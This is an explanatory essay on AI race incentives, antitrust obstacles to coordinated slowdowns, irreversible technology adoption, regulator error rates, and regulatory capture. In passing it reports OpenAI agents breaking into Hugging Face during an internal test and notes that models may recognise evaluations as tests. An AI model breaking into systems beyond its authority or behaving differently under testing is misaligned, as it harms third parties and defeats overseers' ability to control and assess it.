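| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

These percentages illustrate the direction in which competition pushes and are not forecasts. They also illustrate the model's most surprising result, that information can make a race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. In this example, a leader that is 0.25 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%.

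There are exceptions. If capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. If capability and enmity both matter little, the race can be safer when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) later questioned the result about information more directly. It models states racing to build a dangerous military technology. In the model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, public information was less risky than private information. Armstrong and colleagues' result therefore doesn't prove that labs should keep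 their progress secret.

The larger objection is that the model assumes a race with one winner and one finishing line, whereas real labs release AI systems every few months and the company in second place can still earn billions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also notes that the model assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. In reality, the lab responsible might suffer most, which would give it an extra reason to be careful.

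These differences probably make real competition less dangerous than it is in the model, but the pressure remains as long as a lead is valuable and caution can lose it, as when Google kept releasing models in the autumn of 2026 while its rivals held theirs back. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely, so the pressure should grow if labs come to believe that the first to automate AI research will stay ahead.

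Labs may not slow down even when a disaster would hurt their own owners and staff. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which rivals deploy early however great the shared catastrophe. The intuition is that a lab which expects its rival to go ahead can't escape the disaster by waiting, and would only lose the prize.

### Why labs can't simply agree to slow down

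Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could escape the equilibrium by building trust, merging or agreeing on limits. But competition law exists partly to stop companies from doing such things. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law that protects joint research would only partly protect such an agreement.

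A lab can still slow down alone, because the law applies to agreements. But a lab may be willing to slow down only if its rivals do, and it can't find out whether they would without talking to them. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, employees of leading developers often say privately that their companies' lawyers are a central reason the companies don't cooperate more on safety.

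The government has made the law on collaboration between competitors less clear. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidance on the subject in December 2024, according to American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges Updating the Collaboration Guidelines*. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into what might replace it. Two months later the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but without unlawful collaboration or information sharing, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

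That June, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, which antitrust law might prevent (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In his September essay on pacing, Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, took a different view of the law, saying that the companies didn't need a waiver to work together on safety. Both men could be right, since sharing a test method is much easier to defend than agreeing to train fewer models.

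Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. The suit claims that this harmed paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. A public endorsement of a rival's proposal is weak evidence of an agreement, especially when the companies hadn't settled on any limits, but the suit shows why the lawyers were nervous.

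An antitrust waiver that lets AI companies discuss how fast to develop their products could also let them use those discussions to protect profits or keep out newcomers. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology firms worry that the waiver would strengthen the largest companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver "a ruse" and propose another structure for safety talks.

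A narrower exemption could meet some of these concerns. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, suggests modelling it on the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. The authorities could also promise to judge good-faith safety research under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. That promise would help with research, but it wouldn't settle whether labs could agree on limits to training.

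Regulation offers another way out. If Congress required every lab to wait the same length of time before using a new model to build its successor, the labs wouldn't need an agreement. Each could slow down knowing that its American rivals had to do the same. Foreign rivals would be free to continue, so some pressure to race would remain.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

The remaining argument for regulation would apply even to a single lab with no competitors. Waiting has value if society can learn whether a technology is dangerous and can't easily withdraw it after release.

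Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Every sector of an economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the new technology's quality, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

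Society doesn't know at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster will ever occur. If it is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Twenty years without a disaster would then reduce the estimated chance to about 8%.

A sector should adopt the new technology once the extra output it would get now is greater than the expected loss from being stuck with it. That expected loss is the chance that a disaster is about to arrive, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the value it would then lose. Over time, the chance of an imminent disaster falls and the gain in output rises, so adoption should begin in the sectors where damage would be smallest and spread from there.

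The process can be very slow. In the worked example, half of the sectors that switch can't switch back, and the damage in a sector is between one and five times its output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, it should take about 40 years to reach every sector, and if it improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60.

A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the damage from a disaster would be greater than the technology's benefits. Faster improvement makes a future disaster worse, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses only a small part of them. If the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster improvement is a reason to adopt the technology sooner, though still gradually.

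Private firms in the model adopt the technology too fast, because each counts only the damage it would suffer itself. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax on each sector equal to the damage its firms ignore would correct this, if the government knew enough to set it. A cruder policy is to allow the technology in low-risk sectors and ban it in the most dangerous ones until it has proved fairly safe. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some version of this policy is always better than no rule in their model, provided that firms in every sector ignore part of the damage.

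The 40 or 60 years are not a recommended timetable. The new technology in the example starts out no better than the old one, so waiting sacrifices little at first. The model also excludes growth as fast as many AI developers expect, because the benefits would then become infinite. Acemoglu and Lensman say that the results depend on their assumptions and that the right parameter values are hugely uncertain.

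The most debatable assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. OpenAI and Anthropic learned a great deal in 2026 from failures that occurred only because they were running the models. If people learn mainly from use, they may learn very little during a long delay, while society gives up the technology's benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that this could justify early experiments in a few sectors. It is a weaker argument for adopting the technology everywhere at once, because a small trial can reveal a danger while it is still possible to stop.

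This also suggests that steps that are harder to reverse call for more caution. The case for waiting is especially strong before a lab publishes a model's weights, since it can't recall the copies.

### Customers, reputation and shareholders

Labs also have selfish reasons to be careful. A disaster would ruin a lab's reputation, drive away customers and frighten investors, so the market already supplies some of the pressure that regulation is meant to add.

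In the invented example, the safeguard costs the lab $2.5 billion more than it saves. If a reputation for care brought in more than $2.5 billion in extra business, the lab would buy the safeguard without a law requiring it. That could happen at a company with large corporate customers, who don't want an agent deleting their files or leaking their data.

But customers mostly punish harm to themselves. A model that would help a stranger design a virus may work well for a bank. Customers also can't see most of what a lab does before release, and a lab that takes a 0.5% risk will usually avoid the bad outcome and look no worse than its careful rival. Some customers want speed more than caution. The people who sued over the alleged slowdown did so as consumers who felt they were being deprived of better AI.

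The judgment-proof problem also limits how well stock markets discourage risk. Investors have reason to worry about an accident that would cost a company a tenth of its value, and can press its managers to prevent it. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so they lose no more from a disaster that costs society ten times the company's value than from one that only bankrupts the company. Managers can also have a reason to rush when doing so raises the share price.

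These incentives are therefore likely to work best against frequent, visible failures that hurt customers, and worst against rare disasters that mostly hurt other people, where the potential harm is greatest. Liability follows much the same pattern.

Even where there is a gap, a particular law might not close it. If the government ordered the lab in the example to buy the $3 billion safeguard and the safeguard halved the risk, society would gain a net $2 billion. If the safeguard reduced the risk by only a fifth, the expected saving would be $2 billion, and the order would leave society $1 billion worse off.

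## What regulators may get wrong

A government that orders a lab to buy a safeguard needs to know how well the safeguard works. Critics of AI regulation doubt that governments can know this, or that they can act on it in time and without creating new dangers.

### What only the company knows

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case for this doubt when he argued against central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) pointed out that much of the knowledge an economy runs on concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. A central authority can't get this knowledge from statistics, because they lump together things that differ in important ways. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions, using prices to learn what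 they need to know about the rest of the economy.

A lab's engineers know which safeguards slow a model down, which tests are unreliable and which customers a filter would hurt, so a regulator that prescribed the details would probably choose worse than they would. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that his company has had this problem even with rules it wrote for itself. He says that with a fixed list of requirements, the ones that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. The 95% looks like an illustration rather than a measurement. Anthropic also had full access to its own models and could rewrite its rules whenever it liked, advantages that a legislature lacks.

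Hayek's argument that central planners can't gather knowledge scattered among many people applies less well to catastrophic risk than to cargo shipping. He accepted that well-chosen experts may be in the best position to gather scientific knowledge, although someone still has to choose them. Whether a model can write a working exploit for a browser is mostly a scientific question. Prices also carry little information about harm to strangers, because the company that causes it may never pay for it. And a few companies hold most of the relevant knowledge, which a law can require them to hand over.

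Companies don't always use their knowledge well, either. OpenAI staff saw an alert about the company's agents two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue. Hayek's argument is a good reason not to write training methods or network settings into law, but a weaker reason not to examine a lab's decisions.

### Too early, then too late

Regulators also face a timing problem known as the Collingridge dilemma, after the historian of science David Collingridge, who described it in a 1980 book. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, the technology is part of the economy, so changing it is expensive and slow.

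AI policy has already faced both uncertainty about the risks and, later, obstacles to acting on them. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic suspected that AI might one day help to make biological weapons, but didn't know what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. The company therefore supported transparency laws, which would produce evidence for stricter rules later. By late 2026 the risks were easier to see, but Anthropic was publicly traded, and some customers were suing labs over an alleged plan to slow down.

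Slow lawmaking makes the dilemma worse. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, California took more than a year to bring the narrower SB 53 into force. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, they would make more than two years' worth of progress at the old rate before a law that took as long as SB 53 came into force. Congress has been slower and still had no consensus in December.

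History suggests that the dilemma is real but often manageable. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews several decades of experience with pollution, nuclear power and other hazards. Governments did best when a technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. They let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before making manufacturers clean them up. Parson counts such late action as a success only if the damage in the meantime isn't sudden or irreversible.

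Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest example of his dilemma, but Parson considers it a success too. Nobody could calculate the risk of a meltdown precisely, but there were few plants, competent organisations ran them, and almost everyone accepted the need for strict safety. Engineers could add several layers of protection without knowing which one would matter.

Parson puts AI among the technologies that are hardest to regulate, those so loosely defined that one name covers many activities with different risks. A rule for all AI will probably burden harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. Frontier models are a more promising target because only a few companies train them, much as only a few operators run nuclear plants. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are also familiar harms, even if AI is a new way to cause them. Loss of control is less familiar, so early rules about it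 are more likely to be wrong.

Collingridge thought that some control was still possible. He wanted societies to prefer technologies that they could correct easily, to keep several options open and to avoid depending on a few very large systems. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* shows that scholars cite his dilemma more often than they engage with these answers to it. His preference for technologies that are easy to correct is another reason for caution about publishing model weights.

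Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that labs should adopt rough safety practices early and revise them often, as they do with their products, and that governments should encourage this. He expects that mature risk management could take decades, which he considers too long either to halt AI or to leave it unregulated. But a company can also revise a promise in its own favour, as Anthropic arguably did when it narrowed its promise to pause.

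### Blocking the wrong releases

Even a regulator that acts in time will make two kinds of mistake, approving dangerous models and blocking safe ones. Suppose labs plan 100 releases, 2 of them dangerous. The regulator tests every model and blocks the ones that fail. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

On average, the regulator blocks 1.6 dangerous releases and 9.8 safe ones, so about six in seven blocked releases are safe. Blocking is therefore worthwhile only if the harm prevented by blocking a dangerous release is more than about six times the harm done by blocking a safe one. The table shows how this threshold changes with the test.

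| Test | Dangerous releases stopped | Safe releases stopped | Break-even figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 1.6 | 9.8 | 6.1 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 10% | 1.9 | 9.8 | 5.2 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 2% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| No test, every release blocked | 2 | 98 | 49 |

Reducing false alarms improves the break-even figure far more than catching extra dangerous models does, because safe models greatly outnumber dangerous ones. For the same reason, the test becomes less useful as dangerous models become rarer. If only 2 releases in 1,000 were dangerous, the original test's break-even figure would be about 62.

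Even a poor test can be worth using when the potential harm is catastrophic. Suppose wrongly blocking a release costs society $5 billion and the disaster to be prevented would cost $2 trillion. The original test is then worth using if each dangerous release has more than about a 1.5% chance of causing the disaster. Above about 12%, blocking every release would be better than blocking none. The right choice depends mostly on this probability, which nobody knows how to measure.

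The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this makes such calculations useless as a guide to policy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that insurers can price car accidents because there have been many similar ones, while AI catastrophes have no such record and forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know the 1.5%. But a government that allows a release is also guessing about the risk, and the break-even figure at least shows how large the risk would have to be to justify intervening.

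A false alarm does much less harm if the lab can fix the problem or appeal within a month than if the ban is permanent. The regulator could also give every flagged model a second test and block only those that fail both. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, the regulator would block an average of 1.28 dangerous releases and only 0.98 safe ones, but it would let through 0.72 dangerous models instead of 0.4. However, two tests are often wrong about the same model, for instance if it recognises both as tests.

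Established regulators make both kinds of mistake. According to Amodei, medicines typically take seven or eight years to get through the American and European approval systems, partly because regulators assume that new drugs often don't work or aren't safe. That figure alone doesn't show how many patients the delay protected and how many it harmed.

Nuclear power gives clearer evidence. Parson cites estimates that the Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will cause about 4,000 more premature deaths. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone. To the extent that strict rules and public fear kept coal plants running in place of nuclear ones, caution about nuclear accidents increased the harm from coal pollution. At Fukushima, radiation was projected to cause almost no deaths among the public, while the evacuation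 killed about 50 ill and elderly people. The evacuation may not have been a mistake, though, since it also kept exposure to radiation low.

Nuclear regulation has also been too lax in some areas. Chernobyl combined a dangerous design with reckless operation, and Parson finds that controls on nuclear waste and the diversion of material for weapons have been less strict than those on reactors. An AI regulator that watched only public releases could likewise leave other risks poorly controlled.

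### Too much power in one place

A regulator that can block releases might also abuse that power. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, discusses this risk in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, an article about Claude Mythos Preview. He thinks a licensing body like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, would be unsuitable for AI. In his view, the technology is so general that its risks are too varied for one body to handle, and both the AI industry and its opponents would put political pressure on the regulator. He concludes that licensing would concentrate too much power over such a fundamental technology.

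The range of risks a regulator must judge depends on what the licence covers. An AI regulator wouldn't have to rule on copyright or lost jobs, just as an aviation regulator doesn't have to decide whether people should fly less. Amodei, who wants a system modelled on aviation, would let the government block a model only over the four risks in Anthropic's framework. Even these need different kinds of expertise, and an agency may later seek a wider role, but the task is much smaller than judging everything a model might do.

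Ball's worry about political pressure looks better founded after the events of 2026. In June the government placed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's models, and the White House later reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers. The government did both without a licensing law, so refusing to create a regulator doesn't keep politics out of release decisions. A law that listed the permitted reasons for blocking a model and let the company appeal might leave officials less room for favouritism than they have now. It wouldn't remove the risk of regulatory capture, in which the agency comes to serve the companies it oversees.

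Ball would turn the transparency rules of California and New York into a national standard, limited to the most serious risks, and fund government agencies to test models for threats to national security. Private organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, would check labs' claims about safety and security.

Part of this plan already exists, since METR and Apollo have agreements to work inside OpenAI. Spreading the work among several organisations makes it harder for one official or company to control the result. But as long as access is voluntary, the lab can limit what the public learns, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence. A private verifier also can't stop a release. Ball considers this a virtue, but it means a lab could publish a damning audit and launch the model anyway.

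### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor object to preventing harm mainly by controlling models. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or bans on publishing weights. They prefer to build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

A model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may want to advertise a product or steal a password, and the text can be the same either way. A model that refused every such request would also turn away honest customers. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the theft whether a person or a model wrote the message. Similarly, a company that makes synthetic DNA can screen its orders regardless of where the customer learned what to order.

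They also think that limits on access won't last. Making a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are public and the cost of reaching a given ability keeps falling. In the meantime, limits can weaken defenders, who need capable models to find flaws in their own systems. One leak can undo a country's defence if it relies on keeping models out of the wrong hands, and relying on a few approved models means that a flaw in one can affect every product built on it.

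The journalist Derek Thompson discussed whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They say Thompson accepts much of their view of the economy but thinks AI's unforeseen abilities justify extraordinary rules on what companies may release. In response, they cite the history of encryption, which the US government once tried to restrict because criminals could use it. Courts and later administrations lifted most restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

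In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI could give attackers the advantage for a while, which would put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They therefore disagree with supporters of regulation partly about how long a restriction can work and what governments should do in that time.

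Project Glasswing fits both positions. It strengthened defenders, as Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend, but the defenders had a head start only because Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from everyone else. If comparable models soon become widely available, a hospital that hasn't repaired its software by then will have gained little from the delay.

The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with their view. In 2025 they called catastrophic misalignment speculative, partly because they expected a misbehaving system to fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They thought its developer would then shut it down and redesign it. OpenAI shut down the main model responsible only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

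Hugging Face's own monitoring found the intrusion, which supports the case for resilience, but it didn't keep the agents out. Narayanan and Kapoor also want regulators to focus on how people use AI rather than how companies develop it, with exceptions such as transparency. Rules about use would have had little effect on an internal test at OpenAI. The attack caused no catastrophe, so it doesn't refute their view of the largest risks, but it suggests that some rules on development are needed alongside resilience.

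Resilience also requires a capable government. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the federal government isn't known for doing this well. A state that can't supervise five or six labs may do no better at protecting thousands of hospitals. But the failures would be more scattered. A hospital that neglects its software endangers itself and its patients, while a mistake by a single licensing body could affect everyone.

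### Rules that can change

Lawmakers can reduce several of these problems by choosing how detailed to make a law. A law can state a principle, which sets a goal such as keeping the risk from frontier models at an acceptable level, or a rule, which prescribes an action such as running a particular test by a particular method. Rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage companies to follow the wording of the law without serving its purpose.

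*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with principles and adding rules as knowledge improves. Its premise is that labs are best placed to invent safety measures but can't be trusted to decide alone how much safety is enough. A regulator would therefore let each lab choose its methods, then check whether they met the safety goal. The lab might have to submit a safety case before releasing a model, and officials might work permanently in its offices.

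This directly addresses the knowledge problem, because judging a safety case is easier than designing the safeguards, though still not easy. Schuett and colleagues say governments urgently need more expertise, and until they have it, a regulator may have to accept whatever a lab tells it. Vague principles also give officials discretion, which makes Ball's concern about political pressure more serious.

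How detailed a rule should be depends on its subject. Schuett and colleagues think that lawmakers can already specify what information labs should report about their models. Rules on reporting ordinary software flaws can be specific too, because the industry has long experience with them and knows, for instance, that people who report flaws need legal protection. Methods for preventing misuse change faster, so a law might require a model to withstand jailbreaks to a certain standard without saying how. American nuclear regulation started with concrete rules and added principles later, so there is no single natural order for introducing the two.

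Expiry dates are another way to keep a law from staying in force after the facts behind it have changed. If a law on frontier models lapsed after three years, Congress would have to look at the evidence again before renewing it. This would limit the damage from a bad rule, but a good one could lapse if Congress was deadlocked or opponents blocked a vote. A compulsory review, with the law staying in force unless Congress changed it, would avoid that danger but make bad rules harder to remove.

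Most proposals also limit how many companies they cover. Schuett and colleagues would apply close oversight only to frontier developers, which can bear the cost and uncertainty, and would regulate the great majority of AI systems more lightly. A narrow law spares start-ups with low-risk products and reduces the number of safe releases that a regulator can wrongly block. But it will miss dangers that come from smaller models or that the law does not list.

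Parson would deal with such gaps by letting expert agencies tighten, loosen or redirect controls as they learn, and by giving them some power to decide which technologies the controls cover. An agency could then respond within months to a risk that Congress hadn't foreseen. Parson acknowledges the drawback that some decisions would move from elected politicians to technical experts.

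## How labs' research shapes legislation, and the charge of regulatory capture

Many of the technical experts who might run or advise an AI regulator work for the companies it would oversee, or used to. Today's AI laws also take much of their structure from the companies' documents. Lawmakers may simply have borrowed from the people who knew most about the risks, but critics suspect the companies are writing rules to suit themselves.

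### From a company document to a statute

Lab employees helped plan the regulation of frontier models before most of the rules existed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), led by Markus Anderljung of GovAI, had more than 20 authors, including Brundage and other OpenAI staff, along with employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper recommended safety standards, registration and reporting so that governments could see what companies were building, and powers to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. It also suggested initial standards under which developers would assess a model's risks, let outsiders examine it, use the results to decide whether to release it, and monitor it afterwards.

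The labs' safety frameworks contain much the same steps, though METR, which is not a lab, proposed the idea. Companies then agreed on a common outline at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to set thresholds for severe risk, explain how it would stay below them, and publish the result before the next summit, in Paris. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

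California and the European Union both built on this outline. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have such a framework. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted in consultation with companies and others, gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | Seoul commitments (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | EU Code of Practice (2025) |
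|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The company sets the level of risk it would consider intolerable | The company explains how it sets and assesses thresholds | The company defines tiers of risk and justifies them |
| If safeguards fall short | In the extreme, the company does not develop or deploy the model | The company explains how it reviews safeguards before release or extensive internal use | The company proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable |
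| Changing the framework | No specific rule | The company publishes major changes, with its reasons, within 30 days | The company gives the updated version to the EU's AI Office |
| Legal force | None | State law | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law |

The biggest addition in SB 53 is that developers must follow the frameworks they publish. Legislators also protected whistleblowers and banned materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but they left out the Seoul promise not to deploy. A developer that chose a very high threshold, published it and kept to it could comply with SB 53 while taking risks that other labs would refuse. In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause, and SB 53 did not prevent this because the law doesn't require developers to make such a promise.

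The European code stays closer to Seoul on this point, although the company still makes the first judgment about what is acceptable. It also names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is not in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but it is in a separate document OpenAI wrote for Californian and European regulators. Influence therefore runs both ways, since lawmakers borrowed the labs' format and at least one lab then had to cover a risk it had not chosen.

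In all three texts, the company writes the framework and chooses most of the thresholds. That makes sense if only the company understands its models well enough to do so. It also means labs with an existing framework had much less to change than labs without one.

### How the companies' positions moved

Anthropic wanted weaker rules in 2024 than it wants now. When California was considering SB 1047, the company asked legislators to remove from the bill the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 the company supported transparency laws, and in June 2026 it asked for compulsory outside testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

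Amodei gave his reasons in an essay that accompanied Anthropic's June proposals. He writes that few policymakers would have supported more than transparency in 2023 and 2024, because AI looked like an ordinary consumer technology to people who considered only what it could do at the time. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview changed this by proving that AI models matter to national security. He expects serious biological risks to follow, and writes that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology. If models come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, he would support even stricter measures.

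This explanation fits the order of events, because Anthropic asked for binding rules only after its own model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. But Anthropic was also a much larger company by then and could more easily afford to comply. Its change of position can't show whether the model's findings or the company's size mattered more.

OpenAI has changed its position on regulation more than once. In May 2023 Altman suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. The following year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In its June 2026 blueprint, the company again asked for a federal law, one that would override state laws, and in September it called for mandatory national rules. But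 according to UA.News, the November essay by Altman and Brockman did not explain what role government should play.

The other large companies have been less consistent in supporting binding rules, or have opposed them:

- Google opposed SB 1047. In 2025 it signed the EU's Code of Practice but warned that European rules could slow the development of AI.
- Meta also opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the European code, citing legal uncertainty.
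- xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. Its owner, Elon Musk, had supported SB 1047.
- Nvidia sells chips to the labs and has lobbied heavily against limits on chip exports. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in December 2025 that separate rules in each state would bring the industry to a halt.

All four have signed the White House's voluntary accord, which suggests that they object less to safety promises than to particular laws.

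### Lobbying and elections

The labs spend far less on federal lobbying than the older technology companies, but their spending has grown quickly. In 2024 Meta reported about $24 million, most of it probably unrelated to frontier models. OpenAI reported $1.76 million, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000.

Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light national rules over state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. In June Anthropic also promised "substantial financial backing" for its proposals on model testing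 and job losses.

Meta put $65 million into political spending for the 2026 elections and then withdrew $25 million, according to a report by the journalist Teddy Schleifer quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. That left about $40 million, twice Anthropic's February donation. thezvi takes the withdrawal as evidence that politics was turning against the opponents of regulation. Meta may have had other reasons, but companies rarely take back so much money during a campaign.

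These sums show how much the companies care about the rules, but they don't show that any company has bought a particular law. Much of the industry's money has gone to groups that oppose strict regulation, while Anthropic's has gone to a group that supports it, so at least one side won't get the outcome it is paying for.

### What would count as capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Companies want things from government that they can't get from the market, such as limits on new competitors. The gains go to a few companies, which each have good reason to lobby hard, while the cost is spread across millions of people who each lose too little to organise against it.

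Stigler tested the idea of regulatory capture by comparing rules with the interests they affected. In the 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks, which competed with railways. He found that states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where road transport threatened the railways less. Such a comparison is more informative than asking what a company's executives believe, because they may sincerely think a rule will prevent a disaster and also know that it will help their business.

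For a law on frontier models, good evidence of capture would include all of the following:

- the law costs rivals or newcomers more than it costs its corporate sponsor, or protects the sponsor from a stricter law
- lawmakers adopted that feature because of the company's influence
- a different rule would have protected the public at least as well without the same benefit to the company

A company's support for a law is weak evidence of regulatory capture on its own. Carmakers may support a seat belt rule because it stops rivals from undercutting them, but the rule still saves lives.

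### Protection from competitors

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture based on fear. He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, made a similar charge on 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei proposed that the industry slow down. He said companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, likewise described the proposal as an attempt by Silicon Valley's established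 companies to shape the rules. Gomez runs a competitor, so he also has an interest in the outcome.

The best reply to the charge of regulatory capture is that the proposed rules would not apply to most newcomers. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains, Anthropic's framework covers only companies that train very large models and also have large AI revenues or research budgets. A start-up with ten employees would have no new duties, even if it built products on another company's frontier model. SB 53's framework requirement similarly applies only to large developers. Supporting these laws would make little sense if Anthropic mainly wanted to keep start-ups out.

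The thresholds give less protection to a company that is about to become a serious rival. If testing, audits and security cost every covered company $50 million a year, a lab that earns $50 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one that has just passed the $500 million threshold would spend 10%. A smaller company would have some lower costs, because it has fewer models to test and fewer staff to monitor, but a safety team and an outside audit are expensive even for one model. Lawmakers could reduce the disadvantage by phasing in the duties as a company grows, though a small company can also build a dangerous model.

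The rules would substantially burden the established labs too. Outside evaluators could delay their releases, and the government could block them. Amodei also wants every frontier developer to wait before it uses a new model to build the next one. That rule would most slow the lab whose models help most with research, and METR's estimates suggest that Anthropic gets a great deal of help from its models. But limiting everyone's pace could also preserve the leader's position, since rivals would have less opportunity to catch up.

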